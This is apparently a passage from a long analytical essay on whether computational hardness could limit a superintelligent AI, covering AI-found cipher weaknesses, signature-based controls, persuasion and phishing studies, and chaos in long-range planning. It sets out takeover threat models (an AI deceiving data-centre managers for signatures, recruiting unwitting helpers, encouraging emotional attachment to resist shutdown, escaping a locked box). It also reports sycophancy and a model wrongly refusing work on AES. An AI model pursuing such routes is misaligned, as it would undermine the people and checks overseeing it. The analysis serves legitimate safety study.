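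Many organisations will find this difficult. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defensive changes often provide no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the systems they were meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. This argument applies more to running a company's network than to finding bugs, where an input that triggers the bug gives defenders a clear signal too.

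### Who has the advantage

At the end of 2026, attackers have the advantage over most organisations. AI has made it easy for both sides to search for flaws, but attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write, test and install a fix. Attackers can also choose among thousands of targets, so an AI that wanted money or computing power would only need to break into some of the companies that were slow to install updates.

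The advantage could shift to defenders if software owners have the money and will to protect their software. They can search their code for flaws before releasing it, and each fix protects every user who installs the new version. An organisation could also repeatedly attack its own network. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $17,000. These methods work only if defenders have models about as good as the attackers'. A superintelligence far better at finding flaws than any tool its opponents could use would find the ones they had missed.

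Computational hardness gives little protection against hacking by AI. The basic hardness assumption is compatible with every successful attack described here. The strong form may hold for some flaws, but it is false for many important ones, because AI systems have already found them at modest cost. Formal verification could protect some of the most important systems even from a superintelligence, but only where people do the work in advance. Hospitals, water companies and small businesses run a lot of old software that nobody is likely to rewrite soon.

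## Encryption as a barrier to AI

Cryptographers deliberately block attackers with problems that nobody knows how to solve. If computational hardness can hold back a superintelligence anywhere, it should do so in encryption.

### What a cipher needs beyond P ≠ NP

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that any cipher is secure, because an eavesdropper has to solve only the instances that the cipher produces. Those instances must be hard for nearly every key that users might pick at random. Users must also be able to generate each problem together with its answer, because the intended recipient needs the answer to read the message. The widely used RSA system, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly pick two 300-digit primes and multiply them, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the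 primes from the product.

Building an answer into a hard problem can make it easy to solve. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on subset sum, the NP-hard task of picking numbers from a list to hit an exact total. They began with a list that makes the task easy, because each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, and disguised it with arithmetic. Four years later Adi Shamir found an efficient way to get past the disguise. His method solved the cipher's instances of subset sum but did not make the problem easier in general.

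Most cryptography needs at least a one-way function. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) efficiently but, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. A chance is negligible if, for every fixed c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as the length n of x grows. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

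In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might be living in:

- **Algorithmica:** P = NP, or something close enough to it in practice.
- **Heuristica:** NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.
- **Pessiland:** Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions.
- **Minicrypt:** One-way functions exist, so people who already share a secret key can encrypt messages, but strangers cannot set up a secret key over an open line.
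- **Cryptomania:** Strangers can do this too, using public-key encryption.

The basic hardness assumption rules out only Algorithmica. Internet security as we know it needs Cryptomania, and nobody has proved that we live there.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why public-key encryption is more fragile than shared-key encryption. Public-key encryption needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other unless you know a secret, called a trapdoor. People have found only a handful of mathematical structures that seem to allow this, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Shared-key ciphers such as AES, the most widely used, need no trapdoor, so their designers can scramble the data as messily as they like, which leaves an attacker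 less structure to exploit.

Extra computing power helps very little against a good shared-key cipher. The smallest version of AES has 2^128 possible keys, and a machine that tried 10^18 keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would need about 11 million years, and adding 20 bits to the key would cancel that speedup.

### Containing an AI with hard problems

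Adams suggests that people who want barriers around AI should build them from computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do. He hopes for "boxes that no intelligence can escape" but offers no design. He argues from NP-hardness, which is not enough, because a box built from problems that are hard only in the worst case might be easy to escape in practice. But the proposal works just as well with the average-case hardness assumptions that cryptographers already use.

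A company could encrypt dangerous data so that an AI that copied the files could not read them without the key. A DNA synthesis machine could reject any order that lacked a biosafety officer's digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A data centre could require signatures from three of its five managers before it gave an AI more computing power. Signatures need only one-way functions, so the two signature controls could work even in Minicrypt.

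All of these controls depend on a machine that won't act without a key, so they don't constrain an AI that legitimately holds one. An AI assistant that answers a manager's email has to be able to read it, and encryption can't show whether the assistant is using what it reads for the manager's benefit. The controls also don't apply when an AI gives advice, because people don't check a signature before following it.

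Adams wrote in April 2026 that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI making cryptography obsolete. Events over the rest of the year tested that view.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

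HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of working out how to turn one description of a lattice into another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry if it could be found efficiently, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be. Two copies of the model investigated this question. One stopped pursuing the idea too early, and the other found a way to make it work.

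The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version its designers published as a challenge, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News reports that the released program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. According to Anthropic, the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, but larger keys remain impractical to attack.

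The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which longer keys would spoil. The designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, though Anthropic had told them about the attack in June.

Green found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) mentions that a separate team, using GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. Other new ciphers may have similar weaknesses that specialists have not had time to find. Ciphers can also fail without AI. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum encryption, could be broken in an hour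 on a laptop.

AES held up much better. Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a weakened version, which has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under the same key. At a trillion messages per second, that would take more than a trillion years.

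### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice problems much closer to the ciphers in use. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, are US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards meant to resist quantum computers. They use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make the calculations faster. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits those patterns.

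The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which here means the number of steps grows roughly as n^(c·log n), where n is the size of each structured component and c is constant if the number of components stays fixed. This eventually outgrows every fixed power of n but grows far more slowly than 2^n. Cryptographers had expected the problem to get harder much faster.

A panel of cryptographers examined the papers before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks to break the current standards. Breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The more secure versions add components but keep n at 256, whereas the algorithm does best as n grows.

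CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic, however, reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on ciphers that use unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other proofs strengthen the theoretical case for the unstructured-lattice ciphers. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

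### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies issued a more serious warning, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials also said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

In a follow-up three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the ciphers and are keeping their methods secret. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than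 they had planned.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, tried to work out which ciphers the NSA meant. He noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, which covers the 256-bit curves that secure most web connections, but had accepted RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. The NSA also mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers, so he inferred that ordinary computers could carry out the attack. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, the most common of these curves in official standards, was broken.

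Nobody has confirmed Valsorda's claim, and cryptographers call a system "broken" even when the attack is too slow to use. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would count as a break, yet at 10^18 steps per second it would run for about 40,000 years. Still, if Valsorda is right, AI has overturned a conjecture that had stood since the 1980s and that billions of people relied on.

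A weakness of this kind can also expose messages sent before anyone found it. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a practical attack, and changing the cipher later will not protect those recordings. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because machines can stop accepting signatures made with the old scheme.

### How much to trust the ciphers that survived

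Adams was too confident about particular ciphers. Each one is only conjectured to be hard to break, mainly because clever people have tried and failed, and AI has become good at finding weaknesses they missed. But the same kind of scrutiny has not broken full AES or the post-quantum standards, and it has strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

A failed search for weaknesses in a cipher is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose a cipher has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious weakness, and an AI would find it half the time. If the AI fails, the chance of a weakness drops to about 11 percent. If the AI would find it only 5 percent of the time, the chance drops only to about 19 percent. A failed search by today's models may therefore be little evidence that a superintelligence would also fail. Some searches also fail for lack of effort. Anthropic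 found that its model at first declined to look for better attacks on AES, on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and made progress only after a researcher kept pressing it.

For this reason CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which ciphers they failed to break and how much work they put in. Publishing this may become harder. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and first access to the findings.

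Defenders can avoid relying on a single conjecture by using a hybrid system, which combines two ciphers so that an attacker must break both. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. The real risk is higher because an AI that can break one may be able to break the other. In addition, the most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with one of the 256-bit curves now under suspicion. Combining ciphers based on unrelated kinds of mathematics helps more, as does making ciphers easy to replace.

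On balance, the strong form of the hardness assumption is more plausible for well-designed ciphers than for almost anything else an AI might attack. It is most plausible for shared-key ciphers with long keys and for signatures that need only one-way functions. It is least plausible for public-key systems with a lot of mathematical structure, which are the systems that let strangers communicate safely.

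### Ways around the cipher

An attacker rarely needs to break the mathematics behind encryption. Gwern cites Edward Snowden's leaks, which showed that the NSA intercepted computers in the post to implant hardware, tapped the private cables between data centres, and obtained keys by hacking or through court orders. He concludes that the existence of one-way functions is often "among the least of the factors" that determine whether a system is secure.

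Attackers can also get around encryption by exploiting errors in the software that implements it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in 2014, could expose a server's secret key even though the encryption itself was sound. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server filled the gap with whatever was next in its memory, which sometimes included the key. Before it attacked HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview had found programmers' errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

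Human error also causes data breaches, and Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cites IBM's finding that it causes most of them. Even replacing a weak cipher can lead to mistakes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned users of the post-quantum standards that changing keys in a hurry was more dangerous to them than the new attack.

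Strong encryption still makes a takeover harder. An AI that could forge digital signatures might impersonate any software company and send malicious updates to millions of machines without first breaking into the company. If it couldn't forge them, it would have to steal a particular signing key or deceive someone authorised to use it. Both are possible, but the AI would have to repeat the work for each organisation, and every attempt could be noticed.

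## Influencing people without predicting them exactly

An AI that cannot break a cipher might get the key from someone who has it. Working out exactly what one person knows or will do is often impossible, even for a superintelligence, but the AI could instead find an approach that works on some of the people it contacts. Salespeople and swindlers do this routinely, and AI can already do it too.

### Guessing a password from a conversation

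titotal imagines an employee of an AI company who spends a week chatting with a new model. The employee has also chosen the password, of at most ten characters, for a lock that keeps the model off the internet. The model has the chat log and a month of computing time, and it gets one guess.

titotal puts the number of possible passwords at roughly 10^14, which is too low. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are 36^10, or about 3.7 × 10^15, passwords of exactly ten characters. Counting capital letters separately raises the figure to about 8.4 × 10^17. The model can do much better than a random guess, because people prefer names and words to strings of nonsense, and the chat will show which language the employee grew up speaking. But further clues are hard to interpret. An irritable reply might reveal something about the employee's character, or it might mean that a car alarm went off in the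 night.

titotal adds that even a crude model of a brain, with 100 billion neurons that are either on or off, has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states if only 1 percent of the neurons can vary. This overstates the difficulty, since nobody needs to check every brain state to make a good guess, just as a route planner doesn't need to check every tour. The more convincing version of the example is a password that is the name of titotal's first cat. His parents adopted the cat from someone else, who had already named it, so the chat log contains almost no information about the name. The obstacle is missing data, which depends on neither form of the hardness assumption.

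The task is also hard because the model gets only one guess at one person's password. If it had a stolen file that let it check ten billion guesses per second, it could try all 3.7 × 10^15 passwords in about four days. The task would also be easier if any employee's password were enough. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1 percent chance of falling for a fake message from the IT department, the chance of at least one falling for it would be 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent.

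### How predictable individuals are

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well computers can predict individual lives, the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams used data on American families to predict six outcomes, and that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's first nine years, but the best model for predicting school grades at age 15 scored only 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

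Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). One boy had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again. The data used for the prediction ended when he was nine, so it could not have included any of this.

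Larger datasets and newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best survey-based model identified 66 percent of those who did, and 91 percent of the people it picked out had a child, for a combined score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. A language model trained on official records covering the whole population did slightly worse than an older method using the same records. Sivak and colleagues also simulated chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that it would limit even an ideal survey-based model to a score between 0.86 and 0.94.

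Language models can also imitate particular people, with mixed success. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies. The twins scored 75 percent for accuracy, measured by how close their answers were to the person's on each question's scale. But random answers scored 63 percent, and twins given only 14 basic facts, such as age and income, also scored 75 percent. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20.

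A high accuracy score can be misleading when a model predicts people's answers. A model that answers "3" for everyone on a five-point scale is never off by more than two points, even though its answers don't distinguish one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality tests, where many models' answers stayed close to the population average.

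Richer information about people helps predict their opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also collected their survey answers. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict how each person had answered other questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes.

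| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with basic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model given the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers, but the extra information did not help it predict what they would do in games played for real money. An AI given years of someone's messages might therefore predict their politics well but not whether they would take a bribe.

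There is some evidence that models can infer lasting traits from much less data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that a model could predict these outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 about as well as genetic data or expert assessment could. But predictions from genetic data and experts also have large errors for individuals. Most of the obstacles in these studies are missing information, too few training examples, and chance, which more computing power would not remove.

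### Steering choices with a rough model of people

An AI can influence people with a much less accurate model of them than it would need to predict them. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiley face told them when they had earned a reward. A trained system decided beforehand which squares would earn a reward on each turn. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not simply reward one more often.

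The researchers trained a model of human choices on records of 484 people who had played a normal version of the game, then trained the steering system against this model. When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. The system placed the target square's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it.

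The system steered its own model of people even better, to the target square 76 percent of the time. Its errors about real people therefore reduced its influence somewhat, but it still had a lot. The choices were trivial, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such methods could make someone act against their interests. Researchers have since altered the explanations that an AI gives for its advice in order to push people towards particular decisions, and the people often noticed nothing wrong.

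Trial and error can work without any model of the person. Suppose one version of a message gets a reply from 2 percent of people and another from 3 percent. If an AI sends each version to 5,000 people, it will get about 100 replies to the first and 150 to the second, which is enough to show that the second is probably better, even if the AI doesn't know why.

Feedback can also teach an AI to exploit a human weakness that nobody told it about. People tend to like agreement, so a system that learns from their approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and concluded that this had probably contributed.

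### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion found that knowing about the individual helped very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

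The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised the average agreement rating by almost 12 points, which does not mean that 12 percent of people changed sides. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
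|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |

The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so an attacker would not need the largest model. However, it added much less to models that their developers had already trained extensively.

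Facts and evidence persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to their moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not all have to be true. Across the study, 81 percent were mostly accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were mostly accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Lying did not seem to make the models persuasive, because telling one of them to invent facts did not help. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

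The returns to model size diminish sharply. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds 1.6 points, adding ten points this way would take about two million times more computation. Among models that companies had trained using their own methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size. This supports the idea that greater general ability brings only small gains in persuasion, but the differences in training show that models can become more persuasive using less computation.

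### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people by running similar experiments with human persuaders. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

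| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This weakens the argument that computationally hard problems will protect people from persuasion, because AI won by writing long replies quickly, which is easy for it.

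AI can also get people to act. In the same study, it persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years increased donations by only about 7 pence. No one could lose more than £1, so the result doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

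*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, that used real petitions. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and concentrating on information was the least effective of eight strategies. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Getting sympathisers to act seems to be a different task from converting opponents, and may be more useful to an AI that needs help.

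### Why the effects may be smaller outside experiments

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with the debaters, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

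The participants were also paid for their attention. Suppose a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to have such a conversation, and each moved by 12.9 points. The average opinion of all voters would move by about a quarter of a point, and only about 0.04 points would remain several months later. Opponents could also use chatbots to push voters the other way. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Those campaigns used people, letters and advertisements rather than chatbots, but a chatbot would face the same competition for voters' attention.

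A chatbot that people already consult every day can reach them much more easily. It could bring up a subject many times, which might offset the fading, but Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. The company that controls a popular assistant, or an AI secretly pursuing its own aims through one, would have far more opportunities than a campaign that had to find an audience.

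The computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence is much use for manipulating people. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they compare the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy, where being far cleverer helps very little. The comparison is fair for someone who knows what they want and has no reason to listen. It works less well for adults who are undecided, lonely or short of money. Even a dog will often give up a bone for something better. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at marketing. One result of the persuasion experiments fits their view, since AI had no advantage over the coached debaters once it lost its speed.

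### Fraud and emotional reliance

A fraudster needs only one mistaken click or payment, not a lasting change of opinion. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. Emails that AI researched and wrote on its own got 54 percent of recipients to click, as did emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12 percent. The AI used details it found online about each person, so personal information may matter more for getting someone to trust an email than for changing their politics.

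The same year, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. People planned this fraud and used AI as a tool, but it shows how much one deceived employee can give away. A rule that staff must confirm large payments through a separate channel might have prevented it, however convincing the fakes were.

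Emotional reliance develops more slowly. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

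Some of these attachments have already affected a company's decisions. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned this, but an AI that wanted people to oppose its shutdown could try to encourage such attachments.

### How many people an AI would need

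On present evidence, a takeover that depended on converting most of the public would be difficult, because the effects of persuasion fade and rivals can respond with their own arguments. Mass persuasion could still work, since a superintelligence could hold far more conversations than any campaign, and nobody knows how much more persuasive it would be than people.

Most takeover stories don't require an AI to predict people exactly. An AI might need someone to rent a server, collect a parcel or ignore a warning, and it could pay a person who had no idea what the job was for. If it approached 10,000 people and one in a thousand agreed, it would have ten helpers without having to predict which ten. It could improve its chances by starting with people who already sympathised with it.

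But approaching many people is risky for an AI that needs secrecy. If one in a hundred of those 10,000 people reported the message, the AI would gain ten helpers but also prompt 100 reports. The risk depends on what the AI asks for, since an innocent-looking job offer would attract fewer reports than a request to help an AI escape.

The AI's task is also much harder if it needs particular people. Suppose a rule requires signatures from three of a data centre's five managers, and the AI has an independent 10 percent chance of deceiving each of them. It has a 41 percent chance of deceiving at least one, but less than a 1 percent chance of deceiving at least three. If its chance of deceiving each manager rose to 30 percent, its chance of getting three signatures would rise to about 16 percent. The real figure could be higher, because a story that fools one manager may fool the others. Such rules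 therefore work best when the managers check the facts separately.

Neither form of the hardness assumption rules out influencing people without predicting them exactly. Existing models persuade people with modest computation, even if exact prediction of human behaviour is intractable. The need to win over several specific people who check with one another protects better than the difficulty of predicting any one of them.

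## Long-range forecasting and strategy

Some takeover stories need an AI to foresee much more than one person's reaction. In an example from AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), an AI that can only talk to one person says something that slightly changes the tone of voice that person uses with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with microscopic factories that can kill everyone.

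Such a plan could fail because there are too many possibilities to search, the obstacle Heylighen described. Good heuristics avoid much of this search, as they do in chess, so the obstacle would stop a superintelligence only if the strong form of the hardness assumption held for planning.

The plan could also fail because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so small gaps in what an AI knows eventually ruin its predictions. More computing power can't supply the missing information, so this obstacle would remain even if both forms of the hardness assumption were false.

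### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts works through an example using a simplified pinball table with no slope or friction. The ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and a gap L of at least 5 cm to the next. Suppose we know the ball's sideways position to within a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, two paths that far apart hit it at angles that differ by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the distance between the two paths is at least:

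2L × d/R = 2 × 5 × d/2 = 5d

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. This is more than the disk's radius, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the disk in the middle or miss it.

Better measurements help very little. If we know the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the uncertainty takes about six bounces to reach the size of the disk's radius. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom, only doubles that to 12 bounces. We can't go much further, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

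Weather is chaotic too. According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), detailed simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place give better predictions. Those averages are still enough to predict that January in Stockholm will be colder than July, even though nobody can say whether it will snow there on a particular day next January.

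Chaos probably limits predictions about people as well. AI Impacts reports that uncertainty about chaotic activity in neurons typically grows large in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. If so, an AI could not rehearse a conversation on a simulated person and rely on the real one to respond the same way. It could still persuade people by other means, as existing chatbots do. It is also unclear how much of human behaviour is chaotic, since people are often quite predictable.

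### Plans that need less foresight

An AI could choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, as skilled pinball players do. Nobody can predict a dozen bounces, yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Skilled players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and bring it back. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic.

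Chaos has not stopped human conquerors. The argument that it would prevent a superintelligence from doing much better than people is sound only if people have already found most of the useful patterns in the world, which nobody has shown.

An agent can also react when something goes wrong. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of working. If the agent has to choose every step in advance, the plan succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, the plan succeeds about 88 percent of the time. Some failures, such as discovery by the police, allow no second try.

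A superintelligence can also improve its chances by running several plans at once, just as an attacker can by sending a fake message to many employees, although people who discovered one plan might look for the others.

Chaos can make a system easier to control, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. But the controller has to keep measuring and correcting the system, and loses control soon after losing contact with it. Rivals who can also push the system may cancel the controller's efforts.

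AI Impacts is therefore right that no intelligence could carry out a plan by making a single remark and foreseeing everything that would follow, though it acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on such a plan. A more realistic AI would need to keep observing the world and acting on it throughout its plan, so people could stop it by cutting its connections. Cutting them would not stop an AI that had foreseen everything.

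### Barak and Edelman's argument

An AI that can change course still has to judge which strategies are promising. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that it would have little advantage over people in doing so. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would become far better than people in many fields and might make plans lasting years. Their argument has five steps:

1. Extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict.
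2. AI's advantage will therefore be greatest in work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design. It will be smallest in long-term strategy, which people can judge only after trying it.
3. Developers can build powerful AI that does short tasks and has no long-term goals.
4. An AI that tried to seize control would therefore face people who had this short-term AI to help them.
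5. Its skill at strategy would not give it an overwhelming advantage over those people.

They imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They think the AI chief executive would be at most slightly better than the human one.

AI Impacts agrees that AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect but doubts that it is close to zero. Many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still helps in chaotic systems because good rules of thumb can be hard to find.

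The third step is harder to defend than it was in 2022. Barak and Edelman thought that training an AI on long tasks would be difficult because the AI would rarely succeed and so would have little to learn from. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts. But models can now pursue a goal for many hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it took over AISI's simulated network.

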